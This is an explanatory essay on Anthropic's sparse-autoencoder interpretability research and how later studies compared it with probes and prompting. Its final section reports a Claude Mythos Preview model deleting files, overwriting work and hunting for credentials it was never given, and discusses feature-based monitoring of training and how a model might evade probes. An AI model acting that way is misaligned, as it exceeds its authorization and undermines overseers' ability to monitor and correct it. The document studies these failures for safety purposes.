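# Steven Levy's 2024 WIRED Report on Anthropic's Look Inside Claude

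## What the WIRED report told its readers, and the ideas behind it

Steven Levy is editor at large of the technology magazine WIRED and has written about computing for about four decades. His books include *Hackers* (1984), on early computer culture, *Artificial Life* (1992) and *Crypto* (2001). On 21 May 2024 WIRED published his article "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside". It covers research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, into what happens inside a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. A team led by the researcher Chris Olah had examined one such model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and identified millions of internal patterns that match recognisable concepts, including cities, chemical elements and bugs in computer code.

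This account of the article relies on what others have quoted from it, chiefly a passage in Gizmodo. Levy interviewed the researchers, who singled out a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. The team had mapped a set of neurons (the units of the network) that, when they fired together, indicated that Claude was "thinking" about the bridge. Similar sets of neurons evoked related subjects: Alcatraz, the California governor Gavin Newsom, and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which takes place in San Francisco. The team had identified millions of these patterns, or features, which Levy called "a sort of Rosetta Stone to decode Claude's neural net". All three related subjects also appear in the announcement that Anthropic published the same day. Gizmodo cautioned that Anthropic, as a for-profit company, could have business reasons for presenting its research as it did, and pointed out that anyone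 can read the paper and judge.

The New York Times and TIME covered the same results that week. In the Times article *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, Kevin Roose (2024) reported that there were roughly 10 million features. He described one that was active when Claude talked about San Francisco and another, for sycophancy, that made Claude shower the user with praise when the researchers turned it up. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had reviewed a summary of the work, told Roose it was a hopeful sign for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Deccan Herald's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, a longer reprint of the article, includes Olah's warning that the largest models probably contain billions of features.

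TIME gave safety more prominence. Billy Perrigo (2024), in *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, described a feature for unsafe code. When the researchers stimulated it, Claude wrote a program with an exploitable flaw, and when they suppressed it, Claude wrote harmless code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that the aim was something like "scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone".

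### The black box

All three articles use the phrase "black box" in the headline or opening lines. The phrase can mislead, because Claude's makers can inspect everything inside it. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of its earlier work, notes that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly and can record every neuron at once. But they can't explain why such simple arithmetic produces the behaviour it does.

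The reason is that these models are trained rather than written line by line. Training gradually adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, and no engineer decides what any one setting is for. Roose gives the example of a chatbot that answers "Tokyo" when a user asks which American city has the best food. An engineer can't look for the faulty line of code, as they could in an ordinary program, because there isn't one. Amodei has written that for decades the conventional wisdom was that such models were inscrutable, and he credits Olah as one of the first to try to understand them systematically.

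While a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each neuron contributes a single number to them. Most neurons don't stand for just one thing, so researchers can't read a model simply by working out what each neuron means. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Each concept also involves many neurons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes polysemanticity as a pervasive challenge in the most advanced models.

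For lay readers, Anthropic compared neurons to letters and features to words. Just as letters combine into words and words into sentences, neurons combine into features, and features combine into the model's whole internal state at a given moment. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for businesses, adds that a single letter, with exceptions like "I", means nothing on its own. The comparison explains well why studying neurons one at a time doesn't work, but it is less accurate about how neurons form features. A neuron can take part in a feature to any degree, positively or negatively, whereas a letter is either in a word or not.

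### Superposition

The explanation behind Anthropic's work for why training would produce such a tangle starts from the idea that a feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. In a layer with only two neurons, the state at any moment is a point on a plane, and a feature is an arrow on that plane. If two arrows are at right angles, movement along one does not change the reading along the other. But a plane has room for only two such arrows, and a space of n dimensions has room for only n.

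In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large model has room for an enormous number of features. The drawback is interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active as well. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because rare features are seldom active together. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, has nothing to do with most words in most texts. A network can also remove small amounts of interference with a function such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone.

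Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on invented data to see whether this happens. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

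Representing one more feature lowers a network's error, but it also causes interference, which raises the error. In a purely linear network, the reduction never outweighs the increase. A ReLU at the output sets negative readings to zero, so interference that pushes a reading below zero adds no error when only one feature is active, and representing more features can lower the total error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need their own directions with less interference.

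This is a small-scale demonstration, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition and found that it isn't the only cause of muddled neurons. In their example, a network has one neuron, either on or off, and faces four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the network predicts the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The muddled neuron gives the lower loss, so training produces it. Bricken and colleagues gave up on building a readable model and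 instead worked on decomposing an ordinary one after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool for this is dictionary learning, a family of methods that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper Levy was reporting on, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a version called the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that they trained on Claude's activations. They took those activations from the middle of Claude's residual stream, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers to process than the layers of neurons that feed it, and they chose the middle because they expected it to hold the more abstract features.

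Call one activation x. It is a list of numbers, one per dimension. The first layer, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature i in the dictionary:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

Here w_i is a list of weights as long as x, and w_i·x is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. The constant b_i shifts the threshold above which the feature is active. If the total is negative, ReLU makes it zero and the feature is off.

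The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths alone. Each feature has a direction d_i, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, on top of a fixed starting point b:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training then adjusts all the weights, directions and constants to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a very large number of activations:

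‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared error between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against accuracy. The penalty includes the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the direction, because without it training could reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

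A case with three features in two dimensions is small enough to check by hand. Elhage and colleagues say the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, so this example uses three directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart: d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and d_3 = (−0.5, −0.866). The encoder's weights are the same three lists, and all the constants are zero.

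Now suppose the activation is (−1, 1.73). This is hard to interpret one neuron at a time because both numbers are far from zero and each neuron takes part in more than one feature. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative results to zero, so only feature 2 is active, with strength 2. The decoder then returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.866), which is the original activation, (−1, 1.73).

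The penalty matters even in this example. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 rebuild the same activation just as well as 0, 2 and 0, and so do infinitely many other combinations. The penalty is 5λ for the first set and 2λ for the second, so training favours the description with a single active feature. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate. With λ at 0.1, the sum of error and penalty is lowest at a strength of 1.95, just under the true value of 2.

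The example also shows why the method needs sparsity. If features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.866), and this encoder gives each a strength of only 0.5. If all three are on equally, the activation is (0, 0) and no encoder could recover them.

The autoencoder is given only lists of numbers, with no concepts attached. Researchers or another language model then propose a label for each feature, based on what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. The Rosetta Stone comparison is generous in that respect, because the stone carried the same decree in Greek, which scholars could already read.

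The "set of neurons" in the WIRED passage is also a simplification, though a fair one for a magazine. The team found a direction, which is a weighting over the whole residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning. "Similar sets" of neurons are likewise directions with a small angle between them. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their features simply duplicated single neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the features they sampled, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

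### The one-layer model of October 2023

Anthropic had first tried this on a much simpler model. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and fitted autoencoders to 8 billion of its activations. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron.

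One of those features is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron does the same job. The nearest match is active on a mixture of other languages, and the feature's direction gives appreciable weight to 27 neurons, so someone examining neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

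Bricken and colleagues had picked that feature because it was easy to test, so the broader comparison is stronger evidence. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he could not even guess what the neuron represented. For features it was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. A single judge from the team is weak evidence, but an automated test also favored features. In 74% of cases, Claude could use a short description of a feature to tell which tokens the feature made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for random guessing. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the core results on another one-layer model.

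The features also captured much of what the layer did. When the team replaced the layer's activations with versions rebuilt from the features, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. Bricken and colleagues said to take that figure with "a significant grain of salt", because they expected diminishing returns from adding features to recover the rest.

It was unclear whether the technique would work on a model people actually use. Other researchers had found interpretable features in a six-layer model, which was encouraging, but that model was much smaller than Claude. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Because many features are rare, it might also have to be trained on a substantial share of the large model's training text, and could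 cost more to train than the model itself. In its 2023 summary, Anthropic nonetheless judged that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". Anthropic was less categorical in its announcement the following May, when it acknowledged a "scientific risk" alongside the engineering challenge. Large models behave differently from small ones, and the technique might not have worked on them at all.

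## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and how much of Claude was mapped

Templeton and colleagues labeled item 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary a Golden Gate Bridge feature. To justify this, they had to show that the text is about the bridge whenever the feature is active, and that changing the feature's strength changes Claude's answers in a way that fits the label.

### What activates the feature

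Essentially all the passages that activate the feature most strongly refer to the bridge. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Pictures of the bridge also activate it, even though the team trained the autoencoder only on text.

To measure how closely the label fits, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations from the autoencoder's training data on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the bridge had nothing to do with the passage. A 1 meant the connection was vague or not near the highlighted words, and a 2 meant a loose connection close to them. A 3 meant the label cleanly identified the highlighted text. Opus rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the label, and its ratings fell as the activations weakened.

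Templeton and colleagues do not settle on one reason for the decline. Claude may use the strength of a feature to represent how confident it is that the concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related things. The autoencoder may have separated the concepts imperfectly, and directions that are not quite at right angles may interfere with each other. The label could also be slightly wrong. The researchers are not very worried, because the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. That is a fair answer for steering, but anyone using the feature as a detector would still have to choose a strength below which to ignore it.

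The rating is also limited because one Anthropic model graded another, although the researchers checked a number of examples by hand. They chose the bridge feature and the three others in this test because their meanings were easy to state, so the bridge feature's good ratings are weak evidence about a typical feature.

The ratings also don't show whether the feature responds every time the bridge comes up. The team found this much harder to measure because it is difficult to produce an unbiased collection of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In all six, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This was a small test, and every sentence named the bridge, but it rules out the possibility that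 the feature responds only to an English phrase. According to Anthropic, questions about red suspension bridges also activated the feature. That would be a better test, since such questions don't have to name the bridge, but the company gave no figures for it.

### Clamping the feature

These tests show only that the feature correlates with the bridge. A feature could respond reliably to something without affecting the rest of the network. To find out whether this one had any effect, the researchers clamped it, fixing its strength at a value they chose while Claude ran.

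The procedure starts from the fact that the autoencoder's rebuilt activation x̂ never quite equals the real one, x. At every token, the researchers split x into x̂ and the leftover error. They changed the strength of one feature inside x̂ to the chosen value c, added the error back untouched, and passed the result to the later layers. Everything cancels except the one change, so the new activation is

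x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the activation was (−1, 1.73) and only feature 2 was on, at strength 2. Clamping feature 1 at 10 adds 10 × (1, 0) and gives (9, 1.73). Feature 2's contribution is still there, but feature 1's is five times as large.

The researchers set the bridge feature to 10 times its highest value on the training data and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally replies that it is an artificial intelligence and has no body. With the feature raised, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange color and suspension cables. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* reproduces both answers.

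This is good evidence for the label. The team chose the label by looking at texts where the feature was active, then tested it in a conversation where the feature would normally have been off, so the method did not guarantee the result. The weak point is that the team set the feature to 10 times its maximum. Templeton and colleagues report that they usually had to push features beyond the range seen in the training data to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally appears alongside several related ones, whereas they changed only one. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, Claude's output becomes incoherent, and it may repeat a single token forever.

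### Golden Gate Claude

Later that week Anthropic let the public try the clamped model on its website for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's page introducing the demonstration, gives examples of the model's responses. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

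The programmer Simon Willison tried the modified model on 24 May. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) reports that when he asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". It also gave him a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that called for bricks from the bridge, a gallon of seawater and a trip by hot air balloon or helicopter.

Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to play a part, either through a hidden instruction attached to each message or through extra training. The company called the demonstration "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The intervention was precise in that it fixed the strength of one feature and left the rest of the activation alone, but its effects were much less precise. Willison's recipe was useless, so the clamp had damaged an unrelated skill as well as making the model keep bringing up the bridge.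 *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) helps explain why. Anthropic had added the bridge's direction to Claude's internal representation of every word.

The effect may also be harder to obtain than the demonstration suggested. In November 2025, a developer posting as dlouapre on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who knew of no public reproduction, attempted one in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. The developer concluded that it is "not as easy as one might think".

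### The quoted passage, phrase by phrase

The autoencoder learns all the features in a dictionary together, in one training run. Finding the bridge feature led the team to search through features it already had. Gizmodo got this order wrong when it introduced its quotation from Levy by saying that once the team had decrypted one feature, "it led to others". Quartz carried the same text.

A list of neurons isn't enough to specify a direction. In the three-feature example, features 2 and 3 have the directions (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), which differ only in the sign of the second coordinate. Both directions use both coordinates, so a list of the coordinates involved would be the same for each.

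In the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no close match among single neurons. The bridge feature belongs to the largest dictionary, so the figure describes features in general rather than this one specifically. When the researchers inspected a random set of the best-matching neurons, they saw almost no resemblance in meaning between the neurons and the features.

The researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each from some of its activations, then used the explanation to predict activations it had not seen. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the features. Random features also fitted their descriptions significantly better on the 0-to-3 scale than random neurons from the previous layer. These results provide evidence that the bridge test could not, because nobody had selected these features for being easy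 to understand.

WIRED is hardly to blame for the neuron wording, since Anthropic described features as "patterns of neuron activations" in its announcement, and the page for the public demonstration used the phrase "specific combination of neurons". "Combination" is the better word if it means a weighted sum, but few readers would take it that way.

When the bridge feature is strongly active, it is fair to say that Claude was "thinking" about the bridge, at least in the sense that the text is about the bridge. When the feature is weakly active, the text may be about another landmark. "Thinking" also suggests that Claude uses the idea to produce its answer. Templeton and colleagues tested how features affect an answer by giving Claude the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looking for the features that did most to make it continue with "sad" rather than "happy".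 Two stood out, one for a wish to be alone and one for sadness. But some of the most active features were much shallower, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be". Across this sentence and one other, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the answer was just 0.12. Clamping the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum shows that it can take over an answer, but we can't tell from its activation alone how much it contributes at its usual strength.

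*Similar sets of neurons.* The team measured how close two directions are by cosine similarity, which divides the product of the directions by their lengths:

cos(d_i, d_j) = d_i·d_j / (‖d_i‖‖d_j‖)

The cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that are opposite. Any two of the directions in the triangle example have a cosine of −0.5. The team found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, close to the bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Besides the three neighbors that WIRED named, Anthropic listed Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and the 1906 earthquake.

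Levy's examples are right, but "when similar sets of neurons fired" wrongly suggests that the team compared neurons as they fired. It compared the features' stored directions, which it could have done without giving Claude any text. The result is also somewhat impressionistic. Templeton and colleagues examine three neighborhoods, around the bridge, immunology and inner conflict, and conclude that distance "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space", but they do not measure how often it does.

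### Millions of features

The claim that the millions of features are "a sort of Rosetta Stone" depends on how much of Claude they cover. The team trained three dictionaries on the same layer. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the share of dead features rose steeply with dictionary size. The live counts below are calculated from the team's percentages.

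| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live, approximately | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the features counted as dead may be rare. A concept that appears at random once per 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that length. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead features.

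Published counts of the features differ by a factor of three. Anthropic's announcement, VentureBeat and WIRED said only "millions", which is accurate under any of these counts. The New York Times reported roughly 10 million. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* also gives 10 million and attributes the number to Anthropic's post, which doesn't contain it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, put the figure at over 30 million, which matches only the full size of the largest dictionary, including dead features. About 12 million is the most defensible number for a single dictionary, so the Times was closer than Amodei.

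None of these is a count of the concepts in Claude, as the last column of the table shows. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. The researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also cover subjects that smaller ones lack. The two larger ones have a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the smallest has nothing similar. There is therefore no obvious size at which to stop. Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and they wonder whether that is the right way to frame the question.

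### What the dictionaries missed

The activations rebuilt from each of the three dictionaries account for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. The features don't describe the remaining variance, which is up to 35% at this one layer.

It isn't clear how much that third matters to the model. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, which describes similar work on a rival model, gives a more useful measure. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by its autoencoder, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Many of the features OpenAI found were also hard to interpret, with no clear pattern. These results can't be applied directly to Claude because the model and autoencoder were different, but they suggest that what an autoencoder leaves out can hurt a model's performance.

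Templeton and colleagues also looked directly for concepts that had no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. To test whether a concept had a feature, the team gave Claude a short phrase naming it and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then described what each feature responds to, and a person decided whether the description singled out the concept. The standard was strict enough that a feature for "mid-20th century physicists" would not count as one for Richard Feynman, and a feature for such physicists and "especially Richard Feynman" would only just count. Even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or around 19 of the 32. The true share may be a little higher, because a borough's feature could have been active but outside the top five.

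Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mostly on how common it is. The team tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In every category, the larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature was always slightly below one divided by the number of live features.

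About 35% of the 33.6 million features in the largest dictionary are live, or roughly 12 million. So a concept has an even chance of having its own feature if it is mentioned slightly less than once in 12 million tokens, which is about as much text as a hundred novels. A concept much rarer than that will probably have no feature of its own, and one that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

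A missing feature doesn't mean the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The dictionary may represent the missing boroughs through similar combinations. But anyone looking up one of those boroughs by name would not find a single entry for it, which is a serious gap in a decoding tool.

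### The cost of a full map

Templeton and colleagues think it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of all the features. Amodei supposes that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, of which 12 million features would be about 1%. OpenAI guesses that the most advanced models have billions to trillions. These are all guesses, and feature splitting makes it unclear exactly what is being counted, but nobody involved thinks the map is nearly finished.

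Finding the rest by the same method would take vastly more computing. The computing needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the amount of data must also grow in proportion to the number of features, so the total computing rises with the square of the dictionary's size. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, a factor of 83, would take around 7,000 times the computing. This rough calculation assumes that the share of dead features stays the same, but it has been rising.

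The mapping also covers only one layer, and the researchers believe that many features are spread across several. If later layers hold part of a feature, an autoencoder trained on a middle layer can't interpret it properly, however large the autoencoder is. The researchers estimate that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training Claude did, and they write that this "won't be tenable" without far more efficient algorithms. Anthropic told the public that the cost would "vastly exceed" that of training the model. Olah was a little more hopeful in the Deccan Herald reprint, saying that only the richest AI companies could afford to try.

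The Rosetta Stone is also a fragment, but scholars could use it to learn the script because what they worked out from one text applied to others. Anthropic's feature dictionaries carry over less well. A label for the bridge feature doesn't help with a London borough that has no feature, and a dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer applies only to that layer of that model. Anthropic's description of a "rough conceptual map" of Claude's internal states halfway through its computation is less memorable than Levy's phrase but more accurate.

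## What the method has contributed to safety work since 2024

In May 2024 Anthropic hoped that features would help people monitor models for dangerous behavior and steer them away from it. Golden Gate Claude and the unsafe-code demonstration that TIME described showed that features can change a model's behavior, but not that they do so better than existing methods. Over the next two years several teams compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with existing methods, and the SAEs mostly did worse.

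### Steering and detection in AxBench

In October 2024, Anthropic published a study on steering features to reduce social bias. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several studies that found steering gives some control over a model but weakens some of its abilities.

AxBench is a much broader comparison. Wu and colleagues took sets of 500 concepts from published labels of SAE features in two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their worked example is the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they collected 144 short training examples, half of which contained it. They then tested each method on detecting the concept in new texts or steering the model to include it in an answer.

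Difference in means, a rival method that needs no autoencoder, averages the activations on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the user's instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

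3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question gets grades of 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33. Golden Gate Claude would often have scored badly on this test.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages that Wu and colleagues report:

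| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Poor labels caused much of the detection problem. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still only about as good as counting words. Picking features this way didn't improve steering at all, so bad labels can't fully explain the problem there. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels lean toward individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

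Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. With their own procedure for selecting and labeling features, SAEs came close to LoRA's steering score. This is a real improvement, but LoRA scored well below a written prompt. The procedure is also supervised, which removes part of the appeal of SAEs, since they learn features without labels.

### Detecting harmful requests

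In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features could be used to monitor Gemma 2 9B for harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already be able to do something that simpler tools can't.

The simpler tool was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The team set the weights using 4,046 labeled prompts, then tested the probe on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of these were harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways, and others only looked harmful. The researchers had expected SAEs to have an advantage on this test. A probe that can use every number in the activation may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and one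 limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to do so.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe restricted to one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

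The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, instead of the original activation, x, and this probe too did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent. Whatever the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left out may likewise include useful information.

SAEs did help the team clean up its data. Active features revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, which a probe could have used to tell them apart without detecting harm. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on this kind of task with simple methods. They also found that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. The two studies share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent.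 Smith and colleagues nonetheless found the accumulated evidence strong enough to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

All these comparisons start with a concept somebody has already chosen, which suits methods that learn from labeled examples. SAEs should have the greatest advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues still expected them to be useful for investigating unexplained behavior in models.

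In his October 2025 WIRED article "Why AI Breaks Bad", Levy writes that models are improving "much faster than the efforts to understand them". That year's results fit his description, since researchers had spent much of the year establishing that their most prominent tool performed worse than a weighted sum at a basic safety task.

### Overly aggressive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the model sometimes took drastic steps that users had not authorized, such as deleting files or overwriting another programmer's work. To investigate this unexplained behavior, the researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used it alongside several other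 tools.

Anthropic researchers used the method partly to monitor the model's training. They selected features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behavior, and regularly sampled training sessions. If a feature's peak activation in a session was in the top 1% of a reference set, the system flagged the session. Claude then grouped the flagged sessions and removed those in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining sessions. In one session, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored.

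This is close to what Anthropic had hoped for in 2024, although it doesn't report how many problems the system missed or whether linear probes would have caught the same ones. The company fixed some of the training problems it found this way but never trained the model directly on the feature readings. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that a model trained to avoid a pattern that linear probes detect may come to represent the same concept somewhere else.

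In one session the researchers studied, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active as the search began and strengthened as it continued. Another, for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model proposed some of its most intrusive steps. Features for persisting after failure and for finding a reward were also active. Anthropic concludes that the model represented the search as risky, but it found no clear evidence that the model represented it as wrong.

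Turning down the risky-code feature is the obvious remedy, so the researchers tested it by rerunning the session many times while adding a multiple s of the feature's direction to the activation at every token. With a negative s, the model looked for credentials less often and continued the task by ordinary means. With a strongly positive s, it also looked for them less often, because it stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other sessions, misconduct became more frequent with a moderate increase and less frequent with a larger one.

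According to Anthropic, such a feature makes the risky idea more likely to come up, and also carries a negative connotation that leads to refusal when the feature is strong enough.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that at low strength the model considers a risky step in 10% of runs and always takes it. At medium strength it considers the step in 80% of runs and refuses in a quarter of those, so it takes the step in 60% of runs. At high strength it always considers the step but refuses 95% of the time, so it takes the step in 5% of runs. Reducing the feature from high to medium would then raise the rate of risky steps from 5% to 60%, and reducing it further to low would bring the rate down to 10%. Suppressing a feature for risky conduct could thus make that conduct more common, because the warning that leads the model to refuse may weaken before the model stops considering the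 step.

Alexander writes that this happened when Anthropic blocked the features for security risks and unsafe code. The system card does not support this claim. In the credentials case, suppression reduced the search. The closest result in the card concerns directions for awareness of being tested, which the researchers found by contrasting pairs of prompts, without an SAE. Suppressing those directions modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse.

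The evidence for the two-effects explanation is suggestive. The ten emotion directions most similar to the risky-code feature are all for negative, agitated emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top, but the resemblance is faint, with a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

The result also complicates the 2024 demonstration that TIME described, in which stimulating an unsafe-code feature made Claude 3 Sonnet write an exploitable program. Strongly amplifying a feature with almost the same label made Mythos Preview refuse. The models and tasks differed, but evidently nobody can tell from a label whether amplifying a feature will encourage or suppress the behavior it names.

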